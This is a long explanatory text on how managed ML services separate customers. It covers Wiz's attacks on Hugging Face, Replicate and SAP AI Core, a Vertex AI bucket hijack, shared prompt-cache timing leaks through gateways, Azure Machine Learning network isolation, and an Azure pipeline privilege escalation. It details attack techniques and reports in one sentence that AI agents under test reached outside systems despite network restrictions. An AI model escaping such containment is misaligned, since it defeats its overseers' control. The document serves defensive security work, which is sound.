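Speed hardly matters here, since a customer normally checks a VM before sending data, not with every request. Who makes the promise matters more, as does how quickly they withdraw it when they sell a server or discover an attack. An attacker could also steal a server's key before the provider buys the machine, so Sakurai suggests resetting its attestation secrets on arrival. None of these schemes helps if a technician attacks a server inside the provider's data centre, because that server is on the list and reports forged with its key will pass the check.

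## Hosting strangers' models: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core

A company that doesn't want to run its own servers can give its model to a hosting service. The customer uploads a model file, or a container image containing the model and its software, and the service runs it on a Kubernetes cluster alongside other customers' models. Almost anyone can open an account, so a medical company's model may run next to a stranger's. In 2024, Wiz published investigations of three such services. In each one, its researchers started as ordinary customers and found a way to reach other customers' data.

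### Why loading a model can run its author's code

In memory, a trained model consists of many Python objects, such as layers, settings and tables of weights. Pickle, Python's built-in tool for saving objects, writes a file of steps for rebuilding them. A step can call a function, and whoever writes the file chooses the function and its arguments. That function could start another program or open a network connection. Loading the file runs these steps. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the function runs before the receiving program can check what kind of object it has loaded.

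Hugging Face, which runs a popular public repository of models, recommends safetensors, a safer format than pickle that stores only numbers and a description of their layout. Many developers still use pickle, so the company allows it but scans uploaded files and puts a warning on suspicious ones. At the time of Wiz's tests, it would still run a model with such a warning. The warning helps people decide whether to download a model, but it doesn't protect other users of the cluster from an attacker who uploads a model to run there.

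Replicate accepts whole container images, and SAP AI Core accepts a description of a job to run. Customers of both can therefore run any program they like, and banning pickle wouldn't have helped either service. A hosting service has to assume that the code in a customer's container is hostile.

### Hugging Face

Wiz examined three of Hugging Face's services and published the results on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Wiz describes attacks on two of them. One, the Inference API, lets people try out models from the repository. The researchers added their own code to a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, uploaded the copy as a private model and sent it a request. Their code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

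The pod failed to isolate its workload because it could reach its node's metadata service, which returned the node's identity. The researchers used this identity to obtain a token that gave them a node's rights in the cluster. They could then list the pods and read secrets, the passwords and keys that Kubernetes stores for workloads. Wiz calls this a container escape, although the steps it describes don't involve a kernel flaw. It says the secrets could have led to access to other customers' models.

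Amazon's platform commonly left the metadata service open to pods by default. Wiz recommends using the newer version of the service with a hop limit, which makes a reply expire before it passes from the node into a pod.

The other service that Wiz attacked, Spaces, hosts small AI applications. Hugging Face builds each one into a container image from the customer's instructions. The finished application ran in a tightly restricted container, but the build also ran the customer's commands, in a different environment that could reach an internal registry of container images. Many customers shared this registry, and it didn't limit them to their own images. The researchers could have read or overwritten any image in it, so an attacker could have planted code in another customer's application. Wiz advised Hugging Face to require a login even for internal registries.

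Hugging Face replied that it had fixed all the issues related to the attack and further isolated the areas where models run, but it gave few technical details. By then it was also using Wiz's commercial products, so the two companies' praise for each other is weak evidence.

### Replicate

The flaw described in Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* was harder to reach. Replicate ran each customer's model in a container next to a trusted program called director, which collected requests from the rest of the system and passed them to the model. Only director had the passwords for Replicate's internal services, and the model was not supposed to be able to connect to any important part of the system other than director.

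Several of these restrictions worked. The researchers' container couldn't control director's processes, had no account on the cluster and had no special rights over the node. But containers in the same Kubernetes pod share a network namespace, so the researchers' container used the same network connections as director. Their program also ran as root inside the container, with permission to capture and alter network traffic.

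Director had an unencrypted connection to a database that held a queue of requests and answers for many customers. The researchers didn't know the database's password, but director had already logged in, so they could insert their own commands into its connection.

To avoid touching anyone else's data, they targeted a request from their own second account. They changed the address where Replicate sent the result, received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could alter the answer. An attacker could have read the patients' letters as the medical company sent them in and falsified the summaries it got back.

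Three Replicate employees gave the company's account under their user names (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*). They had known that the internal traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them more time, and they had missed the shared namespace. On 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after Wiz advised doing so and just over two weeks after the first report, Replicate removed the special network permissions from all model containers. From 20 February it also encrypted all internal traffic from the pods. The company found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

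Both repairs protect the route to the queue without dividing the queue between customers, so someone who found another route could still have reached every customer's requests.

### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core lets businesses train and run models on data they keep in SAP's systems and other clouds. Customers therefore store access keys to those systems in the service, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers than a site for trying out chatbots.

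Wiz's *SAPwned*, from July 2024, describes two main restrictions on pods. An automatic check rejected dangerous settings, such as running as root, before a pod started. Inside the pod, a proxy (a program that handles other programs' network traffic) blocked access to most of the internal network.

The check missed two settings. One let the customer's program look into the proxy's processes and copy its access token. The other let the program run under the proxy's user account. The network rules exempted this account because the proxy has to send traffic itself, so the program could contact the internal network freely.

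Many services on that network accepted any request. Six file stores containing training data and code, sorted by customer, needed no login. A logging server exposed keys to SAP's storage at Amazon. Worst of all, a server that installed software on the cluster accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it. The researchers used it to install a package that made them administrators of the whole cluster.

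As administrators, they could read the access keys that customers had stored. They retrieved the keys to their own accounts at Amazon, Docker Hub and SAP's database service in readable form. An attacker could have used other customers' keys to enter those customers' accounts outside SAP's platform.

Wiz reported to SAP on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw 22 days later. Twelve days after that, Wiz used two new flaws to bypass the fix. According to SecurityWeek, Wiz found five flaws in total, and SAP had patched them all by 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

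### What the container could reach

| Service | What connected the tenants | What the researchers could reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Inference API | The node's credentials | Secrets stored in the cluster | Wiz advised keeping pods away from the metadata service; Hugging Face reported the issue resolved |
| Hugging Face Spaces | An image registry | Other customers' container images | Wiz advised requiring a login; Hugging Face reported the issue resolved |
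| Replicate | A message queue, reached through the pod's shared network | Other customers' prompts and answers | Fewer network permissions, encrypted traffic |
| SAP AI Core | File stores and cluster administration | Customers' files, models and cloud keys | Patches for all five bugs |

All three companies let customers run code in their own containers, and the harm came from what those containers could reach. The researchers mostly used access that the providers had left open. Wiz's later work on GPU software, which *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) lists alongside these three services, attacked the container's isolation directly.

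Running each pod in its own VM, the usual advice for hostile code, would not have been enough. The researchers reached the registry, the queue and the file stores over the network, and code in a VM with the same network access could have done the same. At Replicate, director and the model would probably have shared a small VM, since they belonged to one pod.

Wiz partly blames Kubernetes. A managed service should keep its control plane apart from the machines that run customers' code, but Kubernetes connects the two through shared identities, shared machines and networks separated only by software.

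It is hard to say how common such faults were in 2024, because Wiz chose which services to test, doesn't give a full count of those it examined, and sells tools for finding this kind of mistake. But the findings are reliable, because all three providers acknowledged the faults and fixed them.

### PEACH

Wiz had already developed a method for reviewing how well a cloud service separates its customers. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* explains that the reviewer looks at each interface customers can use and asks how complex it is, whether customers share it or each get their own copy, what kind of boundary surrounds it and how strong that boundary is in practice. The letters of PEACH stand for five aspects of this strength, which Wiz defines on the framework's website. SAP AI Core did badly on all five when Wiz examined it.

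| Aspect | What it requires | SAP AI Core in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Tenants and hosts have as few permissions as possible | Customers could run programs as the proxy's user; the installation server could create cluster administrators |
| Encryption | Each tenant's data has its own key | Cluster administrators could read customers' cloud keys in plain text |
| Authentication | Each tenant proves its identity to the control plane with its own key | The installation server accepted anyone's commands |
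| Connectivity | Connections between hosts are blocked unless the tenants involved approve them | Customers could switch off the network restrictions from inside the pod |
| Hygiene | No unnecessary passwords, software or logs | The logging and installation servers revealed passwords and keys |

The connectivity failure is the most instructive because Wiz had seen it before. Its worked example for PEACH is ChaosDB, a 2021 flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database. The network rules there also applied only inside the customer's container, where an attacker who gained enough rights could change them. The customer could not have changed a rule enforced on the host or elsewhere in the network.

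PEACH offers three kinds of remedy: simplifying the interface, strengthening the boundary and giving each customer a separate copy of a shared component. Simplifying the interface is of little use to a service whose purpose is to run other people's programs. Wiz considers well-configured virtualisation suitable for interfaces of any complexity, but the SAP case shows that the services around the VM need equally careful configuration. Separate copies would have limited the damage at Replicate, where all customers' requests shared one queue, but they cost money, and a service with thousands of small customers may not want a queue for each.

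The framework also depends on the reviewer knowing how the system really works. Replicate's engineers believed their network isolation was sound, so they would presumably have given themselves a good score for connectivity.

### Google Vertex AI in 2026

Two years later, researchers found a similar chain of weaknesses at Google. On 5 March 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's managed machine-learning platform.

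The software first copies a model to a storage area called a bucket. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, and the software built the default name from the customer's project name and region, so outsiders could predict it. If a bucket with that name already existed, the software used it without checking who owned it. An attacker could create the bucket first, in their own account, and the software would copy the victim's model into it.

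In Unit 42's test, an automated program replaced the uploaded model with a malicious one 1.4 seconds after the upload, before Google's service collected it at about 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, pickle ran the attacker's code on Google's machines. The code then requested a token from the metadata service, much as Wiz's researchers had done at Hugging Face.

The token was far too powerful, giving access to the files of other models in the same Google-managed project, to internal logs and to the names of the victim's database tables. Unit 42 ran the experiment in its own test environment, so it doesn't show that the token would give access to an unrelated customer's models. The boundary between customers had already failed when the model was uploaded.

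The attack worked only if the victim had never used the default bucket in that region and hadn't specified a different one. Google added a random part to the default bucket's name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, but customers had to install the new version themselves.

As in 2024, a model file could run code on a serving machine whose identity had broad permissions. However, the attacker no longer needed to upload their own model.

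### What a shared prompt cache reveals

Customers who only want answers from a model often share one serving program, with no container separating them. The program's key-value cache saves work when a prompt starts with the same tokens as an earlier one. NVIDIA gives the example of a travel assistant that puts the same 30 tokens of instructions before every customer's question.

The saving can also reveal what other customers have sent, because the answer starts sooner when the beginning of the prompt is in the cache. If the retailer and the medical company use the same serving program, someone with access to the retailer's account could send the text of a particular letter and measure the delay. A fast reply would suggest that another customer had recently sent the same letter.

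Most large providers prevent this by giving each customer account or organisation a separate cache. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested what happens when a gateway merges the accounts again. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many AI providers. It normally uses its own credentials, so all its customers look like one organisation to the provider.

In November and December 2025, Fahey sent about 9,000 requests to models at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. A simulated victim sent a random text of 4,096 tokens, and a simulated attacker then sent a text with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey compared the attacker's waiting time with that for a completely new text, and checked whether the provider reported any tokens as cached. Each test used 250 pairs of measurements.

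| Provider | Separate accounts, direct access | Separate OpenRouter accounts | OpenRouter, with customers' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | 100% of requests hit the victim's cache | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | First token arrived after 386 milliseconds instead of 428 | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of requests hit the victim's cache | No sharing found |

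The Fireworks difference is only 42 milliseconds, but the chance of such a result without a real effect is about 4 in 10¹⁵. The OpenAI result is weaker. Fahey counted cache reports as a detection only if more than half the requests hit the cache, and only 4.8% did. Still, two random texts of this length would practically never match by accident, so the hits need an explanation. At Groq, the attacker didn't have to measure time, because the provider's response included the number of tokens that came from the cache.

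OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code. Fahey sent an invitation and got no further response.

The following summer, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, still found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 widely used models on OpenRouter. They found none on the route they tested for one other model, and the remaining 15 were untested or gave inconclusive results. All five open-source gateways they tested also leaked when two customers used the same provider credential, and none gave each customer a separate credential by default. As at Hugging Face, a shared credential connected customers whom another part of the system kept separate.

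### From recognising a text to reading it

A test for one known text reveals little, and an attacker has to get the beginning exactly right. This is probably one reason the official record of such a leak in vLLM, a widely used serving program, lists its severity as only 2.6 out of 10 (MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025)).

The beginning of a prompt is often public. Sun and colleagues collected 17 sets of instructions that coding assistants send before the user's own request. All were longer than 1,024 tokens, enough for providers to cache them. An attacker who knows the instructions can guess what comes next, one token at a time, and keep each guess that produces a cache hit.

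The team did this on one commercial route with a text they had planted themselves, which had eight unknown positions and four possible words for each. Guessing the whole text at once would mean choosing among 65,536 combinations, but guessing one word at a time left only 32 candidates to test. Real text is much harder to recover because each position has thousands of possible tokens and the cached text may disappear before the attacker finishes. The experiment shows that the method works, but an attacker trying to read a patient's letter would need many good guesses.

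### Separating the caches

The direct fix is to let a request reuse only the results of requests from the same customer. vLLM does this with a salt, a value that the operator attaches to each customer's requests. The program divides a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each block a key for finding it in the cache. If *s* is the salt, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the blocks of text, and H is a hash function, the keys are

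*k*₁ = H(*s*, *t*₁) and *k*ᵢ = H(*k*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ).

Each key depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every key. Two customers who send the same letter get unrelated keys and never find each other's results.

vLLM's documentation says that this doesn't compromise performance. That may be true of the calculation itself, but customers lose the time they would have saved by reusing each other's work. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which up to 30% of requests shared a beginning with another user's request, compared with 9% to 60% for requests from the same user.

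Some researchers have therefore tried to keep one shared cache and hide its effect, for example by delaying fast answers. Sun and Xiao (2026) explain in *Where the Savings Go* why this fails. When a serving program skips some work, every request waiting in line moves forward. On one GPU, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can put their own requests in that line and time them, even if the provider hides the timing of its reply to the suspicious request.

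Sun and Xiao score the test as the probability that it answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability that it does so when the text isn't. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0. With realistic traffic at up to half the server's capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The test works best when no other customer's request arrives during the attacker's short burst. With several servers behind a router, the score for long texts ranged from 0.66 to 1. Random delays could reduce the score to 0.1 on an otherwise idle server, but only if they averaged between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer, which would cancel much of the time saved by the cache.

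Separate caches are therefore the better choice for customers who don't trust each other, as long as each actual customer gets its own. A provider can't separate a gateway's customers if it doesn't know who they are. Separate credentials are also limited in number. Anthropic, for example, separates caches by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more customers than that has to make some of them share a cache.

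Sun and colleagues suggest that gateways insert a customer-specific label into every request, after the public instructions at the start of the prompt. All customers can still share the cached instructions, but anything private comes after the label and so matches only the same customer's earlier requests. They calculated from recorded traffic that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

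## How Azure Machine Learning separates jobs and closes the network

Wiz's researchers reached other customers' data at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP through registries, queues and file stores that the providers' networks left open. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed platform for training and serving models, gives each customer separate storage and a separate image registry. It can also put the customer's machines in a private network that limits what they can contact. The customer chooses how strict that network is and can't undo some of those choices.

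### The workspace and its machines

A workspace is the part of the platform that one team uses. Suppose the medical company creates one to train its model on the patients' letters. The workspace keeps a history of training runs, including logs, results and copies of the scripts. According to Microsoft's *Identify Azure Machine Learning resources*, it doesn't store the company's data itself but refers to data held in other Azure services, such as a storage account. The details needed to connect to that data are in a key vault, a service for keeping passwords and encryption keys. A container registry stores the images that the platform builds for the company's jobs. Azure creates the registry when somebody first builds such an image, according to Microsoft's *What is an Azure Machine Learning workspace?*

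These resources belong to each company's own Azure account, so an attacker who broke into the retailer's registry would still have to break into the medical company's.

Jobs run on virtual machines that Microsoft creates and maintains.

| Type of machine | Purpose | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute instance | One VM on which an engineer writes and tests code | One user for development, though several jobs can run on it at once |
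| Compute cluster | One or more VMs for training, with more added as jobs arrive | Users of the same workspace |
| Managed online endpoint | Answers requests with a trained model | Whoever the customer allows to send requests |

Jobs on instances and clusters, and the models behind endpoints, run in Docker containers inside these VMs. So a hypervisor separates the medical company from the retailer, but colleagues at the medical company may have only a container separating their work. Two jobs in parallel on one compute instance share its kernel, and a flaw like Copy Fail could let one job read the other's files. Microsoft's *Create an Azure Machine Learning compute cluster* describes clusters as shared too, so colleagues' jobs may use the same VM one after the other. A company with two projects that must stay separate would be safer with two workspaces.

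A VM normally shares its physical server with other customers' VMs. Microsoft also lists four isolated VM sizes. A VM of one of these sizes has a server to itself, so no other customer's VM is there to attempt an attack like L1TF Reloaded. The two isolated sizes with GPUs use NVIDIA's Volta chips from 2017, which makes them a poor choice for training a current model. Renting all eight GPUs of a newer server usually also keeps other customers off it.

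Microsoft runs parts of the system that the customer cannot see. Compute instances and clusters depend on Azure Batch, Microsoft's general service for running large numbers of jobs, and on storage accounts that Microsoft owns. According to Microsoft's *Network traffic flow when using a secured workspace*, those accounts are used only to manage the machines and hold none of the customer's data. Microsoft also hosts the database that holds the workspace's metadata, unless the customer provides one. It prepares the operating-system images for compute instances and aims to release new ones every month, so an instance could run a kernel with a published flaw for several weeks.

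### The managed virtual network

Since May 2023, Microsoft has offered to create and run a virtual network for each workspace. According to Microsoft's *Plan for network isolation in Azure Machine Learning*, Microsoft hosts these networks in its own part of Azure, but customers don't share them. Compute instances, compute clusters and managed online endpoints join the network automatically, as Microsoft's *Use managed compute in a managed virtual network* explains. Kubernetes clusters and VMs that the customer attaches to the workspace stay outside the network, so its rules don't restrict code running on them.

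The network's mode determines what the machines can contact. Microsoft's *Workspace managed virtual network isolation* describes two modes and the option to leave the network off.

| Setting | What the machines can contact | Automatic private endpoints | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Anything, unless the customer's own network restricts it | None | The customer can turn on either mode, but must delete and recreate its managed machines |
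| Allow internet outbound | The whole internet | For the workspace and its storage, key vault and registry, if their public access is off | No return to disabled |
| Allow only approved outbound | Required Azure services and destinations that the customer adds | For the workspace and its storage, key vault and registry in every case | No return to internet outbound or disabled |

The ban on returning to a looser mode prevents a hurried administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's password, from removing every restriction with one change. But Microsoft notes that a customer can add enough rules to make approved-only mode as open as internet outbound mode. Anyone with permission to edit the rules can do this one destination at a time.

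Tightening the network later may also be impossible. Microsoft says in its instructions for Spark, a system for processing large datasets, that a workspace created with internet outbound can't change to approved-only. Its general list of limitations doesn't mention this restriction. A company that might need approved-only mode is therefore safer choosing it at the start.

In either mode, the customer can add private endpoints that connect databases and other services to the managed network. Each new connection needs approval on the resource at the other end. Until 30 April 2025, Azure automatically gave the workspace's managed identity permission to approve these connections. Now an administrator has to grant that permission, except for the workspace's own storage, key vault and registry. This makes it harder for someone who controls only the workspace to connect it to the rest of the company's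 data.

The platform also needs several public Azure services. Azure permits them automatically through service tags, which Microsoft's *Configure inbound and outbound network traffic* defines as the address ranges that a service uses. The default rules cover Azure Machine Learning, Azure Batch, Microsoft's login service, its container images, its monitoring service and Azure Resource Manager, which handles management commands. A tag doesn't identify which customer's resource is at an address, so Microsoft warns that service tags aren't enough as the only security boundary and recommends private endpoints where possible.

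For other internet sites, the customer can write a rule with a host name, such as pypi.org, the main public source of Python packages. Azure Firewall enforces these rules. Azure creates the firewall and starts charging for it when the customer adds the first one. The rules cover only ports 80 and 443, which ordinary web traffic uses. In approved-only mode, they can't allow access to Azure storage accounts, so the customer has to use a private endpoint for each account. This restriction is useful because a broad name pattern could match anyone's account, whereas a private endpoint leads to only one.

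The firewall can log which names the machines tried to contact, whether it allowed each connection and which rule applied. Azure collects these logs only after the customer turns them on. Microsoft's planning guide still lists firewall logging as unsupported, but its newer guide for Azure's Chinese regions explains how to set it up. Customers elsewhere should check whether logging is available to them before relying on it to investigate an attack.

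### Who can reach the workspace

The managed network controls outgoing connections. To restrict who can connect to the workspace, the customer needs its own virtual network. The medical company would create a private endpoint for the workspace in that network and turn off public access. Its engineers could then open the workspace from the office or through a VPN (an encrypted connection into the company's network), but someone elsewhere with a stolen password could not open it directly. The company could also choose an intermediate setting that accepts connections only from listed internet addresses.

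Online endpoints have their own public access setting. When it is off, an endpoint accepts requests only through the workspace's private endpoint, according to Microsoft's *Secure managed online endpoints by using network isolation*. Disabling public access to the workspace also disables it for its online endpoints. These settings are independent of the outbound mode, so a workspace in approved-only mode may still accept connections from anywhere on the internet.

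Training machines can also have public addresses, but they must then accept incoming traffic from the Azure Machine Learning service over the public internet. A machine without a public address needs no incoming internet traffic, according to Microsoft's *Secure an Azure Machine Learning training environment with virtual networks*, and costs less.

Closing the storage account interferes with some of Microsoft's functions. For example, the service that produces dataset previews for the platform's website runs outside the customer's network. To use it, the medical company has to let it past the storage account's firewall and give the workspace's identity access to the files. A closed key vault needs a similar exception, because the platform's own servers save and fetch passwords there. According to Microsoft, only certain services can use the key vault exception, and they still have to log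 in and have the right permissions, which keeps out other customers but not Microsoft itself.

### A training job in approved-only mode

Suppose the medical company chooses approved-only mode. Its training job needs several Python packages, the weights of a public model on Hugging Face, and the patients' letters, which are in a separate storage account. Azure builds the network when the company starts its first machine. Building it takes about 30 minutes, and the first name-based rule adds about ten more.

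The default rules let the job fetch its scripts and container image, and save the finished model. The company has to add the other destinations. The table uses the host names that Microsoft lists for Python packages and Hugging Face models.

| Destination | Type of rule | What the job gets from it | What the rule opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storage account with the letters | Private endpoint | Training data | That account only, for reading or writing as the job's permissions allow |
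| pypi.org and the subdomains of pythonhosted.org | Host name | Python packages | Any package that anyone has published on PyPI |
| anaconda.com with its subdomains, and the subdomains of anaconda.org | Host name | Packages from Anaconda, if the job uses it | Any package in Anaconda's public collections |
| huggingface.co and xethub.hf.co, each with its subdomains | Host name | The model's description, settings and weights | Every public model on the site, and any private one for which a program has a password |

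Microsoft tells users to allow pythonhosted.org only if they have changed the default package source. But PyPI keeps its package files there, so most jobs probably need it. Microsoft's Hugging Face list includes several addresses for Docker's image registry, which a job using Microsoft's own images may not need. *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation*, an older edition of the guide, lists six host names for Hugging Face models, and the newer edition lists ten. A job that worked last year can therefore fail because a website has moved its files, and the quickest fix is to add another rule.

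The company also has to choose one of its clusters or instances to build its container image, because a registry behind a private endpoint can't build images itself. That machine needs access to the package sites for perhaps a few minutes. But the rules that allow this access apply to the workspace's whole network, so every training job can reach those sites too, including one that runs for days with the letters. An administrator can turn off a rule after the build, but has to remember to do it.

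Microsoft warns that "any outbound rules you add might increase your risk" of data leaving, and says it can't guarantee protection for data sent to destinations the customer has added. Under the Hugging Face rule, for example, the firewall checks the name of the site but not whose repository a program is using or whether the program is downloading or uploading. If a malicious library in the training program contains the password to an attacker's Hugging Face account, it could upload the letters there without breaking any network rule.

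The company can avoid this by building the image and downloading the weights in a second workspace that has internet access but no patients' letters, then copying both into the closed workspace's registry and storage. The training job would then need only private endpoints, and the company wouldn't have to pay for the firewall. Microsoft already requires something similar for Spark jobs, because packages specified in the job's settings don't install in approved-only mode, even with a name-based rule. It tells customers to upload a complete package to a storage account and connect to that account privately.

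This takes more work, since an engineer who wants a new package has to wait for someone to bring it in. A malicious package could still damage the model or delete files, but it would have far fewer places to send the letters.

### Management commands outside the private endpoint

Customers create and configure most Azure resources through Azure Resource Manager, a control-plane service with a public address. In the current version of the Azure Machine Learning API, most commands go through Resource Manager, including those that submit jobs, create machines and connect data sources. According to Microsoft, a private endpoint for the workspace doesn't isolate these commands from public networks. In the previous version, only commands that created, changed or deleted workspaces and machines went through Resource Manager.

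The training job reads the letters directly from storage over the private connection, so they don't take the same route as the commands. The commands contain information such as resource names and each job's settings. An engineer who typed a password or a patient's name into those settings would send that too, though over an encrypted connection.

Microsoft considers this acceptable for most customers because they already manage other Azure services the same way. That is reasonable for the risk of eavesdropping. Stolen credentials are a bigger concern, since a thief might be able to send management commands from anywhere, even if the company has closed the workspace to the public. The company then depends on its login rules, such as requiring company computers, and on limits to the stolen account's permissions.

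A company whose policy forbids such traffic can set a workspace to block the new interface. But Microsoft deprecated the old one in March 2025, and support for its last remaining tool, a Python library, was due to end on 30 June 2026, so choosing it now would mean running a sensitive project on unsupported software. The old interface also never included managed online endpoints.

### What a permitted destination can reach

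An outbound rule controls whether a program can contact a destination, but not what happens to the data after it arrives. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* sorts the platform's required destinations by whether a malicious insider could write to them. Microsoft's container registry is low-risk because the insider can download images from it but can't upload anything. Azure's storage service is riskier because the insider can open an account on it and send data there.

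This matters most for customers who use their own virtual network instead of the managed one. Their machines need access to Microsoft's storage accounts to start, and customers usually allow this with a tag that covers all Azure storage in the region, including any account the attacker has there. Microsoft's remedy is a service endpoint policy, which allows access only to the storage accounts listed in it and those Azure Machine Learning needs. The managed network is safer to begin with because its default rules don't include the general storage tag.

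Azure Front Door presents a similar problem because it delivers web content for many customers. For the platform's website and its automated training feature, Microsoft advises replacing Front Door's general tag with two specific host names.

Some destinations can also forward data elsewhere. One of Microsoft's example rules allows traffic to Azure Data Factory, a service that copies data between systems. If the training job has permission to start a copy there, it could use the service to send the letters somewhere its own network rules forbid. An internal web service with a server-side request forgery flaw could give the job a similar way around those rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems despite restricted network access, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

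The medical company therefore has to know who can write to each destination on the list and which other systems that destination can contact, as well as whether it looks trustworthy. Narrow permissions help as much as network rules do. For example, a job that can connect to Data Factory but has no permission to start a copy can't use it to move the letters.

### SageMaker and Vertex AI

By default, Amazon SageMaker training jobs run in an Amazon-managed network and can reach the internet. A customer can connect them to its own virtual network and filter their traffic there. A setting called network isolation blocks all outbound connections from the training container, even to Amazon's storage service, and withholds Amazon credentials from it. SageMaker fetches the training data and saves the finished model on the container's behalf. If a job uses several machines, their containers can still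 communicate with one another. Network isolation is stricter than Azure's approved-only mode because a malicious library has no permitted outside destination to misuse. But the medical company would have to put all its packages in the image and the model weights in storage before the job began.

Google's Vertex AI can use VPC Service Controls, which set a perimeter around chosen projects and Google services. Google rejects requests that cross the perimeter, even with valid credentials, unless the customer has made an exception. A training job inside the perimeter can use Google's storage service for the medical company's files but can't copy the letters to an attacker's bucket on the same service. Azure customers need private endpoints or a service endpoint policy to block that kind of copying. A perimeter might also have stopped the Vertex AI attack that Unit 42 reported, if the victim had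 uploaded the model from inside it. The perimeter covers only requests to Google's own services, so to control which packages or models a job can download from other sites, the customer has to route the job's traffic through its own virtual network and filter it there.

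## Where Azure Machine Learning's separation failed

Researchers and Microsoft have published at least 18 findings about failed separation in Azure Machine Learning, dating from December 2022 to May 2026. Nobody has publicly shown one customer reaching another's data. Nine involved failures within a single customer's subscription, the account through which a customer rents and pays for Azure services. Three involved Microsoft's own infrastructure. For the other six, Microsoft has published too little to tell which boundary failed.

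| Boundary crossed | Findings | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one customer's subscription | 9 | Storage keys in logs, an unprotected management program, a hidden way to stay in a workspace and a container escape (all 2023); two leaks of keys to users with read-only rights; altered notebooks; altered pipeline scripts (2025); a notebook that exposes what its reader sees (2026) |
| From a customer into Microsoft's infrastructure | 3 | Server-side request forgery (2022 and 2024); tokens for a Microsoft subscription (2024) |
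| Between customers | 0 | |
| Unknown | 6 | CVE-2023-35625, CVE-2025-30390, CVE-2025-47995, CVE-2025-49746, CVE-2025-49747, CVE-2026-32207 |

The count is rough. It treats the flaws that Wiz and another security company, Tenable, reported in 2024 as one finding because Microsoft described them together. One of the unexplained entries may duplicate a finding elsewhere in the table. The 2026 notebook flaw is borderline because the notebook's author can be an outsider. Counting only official catalogue entries would be even less accurate. The stack.watch list of these entries, *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning*, includes only nine of the 18 and counts none for 2024, the year Microsoft fixed the Wiz and Tenable flaws.

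### Running code through the storage account

A pipeline is a series of steps that the platform runs in order, often on a schedule. The medical company might have one that cleans up new letters every night and retrains its model on them. For each step, Azure Machine Learning created an invoker script, a short Python program that collects the settings and starts the step. The platform kept these scripts in the workspace's storage account and read them from there each time the pipeline ran.

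In 2025, Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, showed that anyone who could write to this storage account could choose what the pipeline ran. Its researcher scheduled one of Microsoft's ready-made pipelines and created a second user whose only permissions were to read and write the storage account. Acting as that user, the researcher replaced the script for a text-cleaning step. The step's folder had the same name in every workspace the researcher checked, so an attacker would know where to find the script.

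At the next scheduled run, the compute instance executed the new script, which fetched a password from the workspace's key vault and printed it to the job's log. The log was in the same storage account, so the second user could read it.

The attacker's further access depended on the identity attached to the compute instance. When the researcher gave the instance a managed identity with access to a key vault outside the workspace, the replaced script could read a password from that vault too. The researcher then tried an instance with a system-assigned identity, which Azure creates together with the machine. If a program on that instance requested a token without naming an identity, it received one for the person who had created the instance. That person had the Owner role on the subscription, which let them manage everything in it and give roles to other people. The script used the token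 to make the second user an Owner as well.

The last step worked because of single sign-on (SSO), a setting that lets programs on the instance act under its creator's Azure account without another login. SSO was on by default. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* warns that an attacker could take over the whole subscription under default configurations, but that also requires an Owner to have created the instance, because the attacker gets only the creator's rights.

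Orca Security also infers from Microsoft's documentation that the instance's identity could change almost anything in the surrounding resource group, a named set of resources within a subscription. But the passage it quotes is about the workspace's identity, and Microsoft says users can't obtain a token for that identity. The route through SSO is better supported because the researcher carried it out.

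The number of customers exposed is unclear. Orca Security's data suggest that at least a third of Azure customers use the service, but the company doesn't say how many let someone who wasn't supposed to run code write to the storage account.

### Who is right about the boundary

Microsoft told Orca Security that the platform was behaving as intended. It considers access to the workspace's storage account equivalent to access to the compute instance, so in its view the second user had not crossed a boundary. After the report, Microsoft added a warning to its documentation, telling customers not to give anyone permission on that storage account unless the person may also use the workspace's machines and identities.

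This reasonably describes how the system works, because the storage account contains programs that the machines run, and whoever can change a program controls what it does. Similarly, someone who can edit the administrator's nightly scripts on an ordinary server is effectively an administrator.

But customers had little reason to expect it. Azure has separate permissions for storage and machine learning, so permission to write to storage looks like permission only to handle files. The medical company might give it to a contractor who removes patients' names from the letters, without realising that the contractor could then run programs.

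Microsoft's argument also doesn't cover everything the researcher reached. Even if the storage account and the compute instance form a single unit, the second key vault was outside the workspace, and the Owner's rights extended to the entire subscription. When an engineer creates an instance with SSO on, anyone who can alter the code it runs can use that engineer's personal rights, including those unrelated to the workspace.

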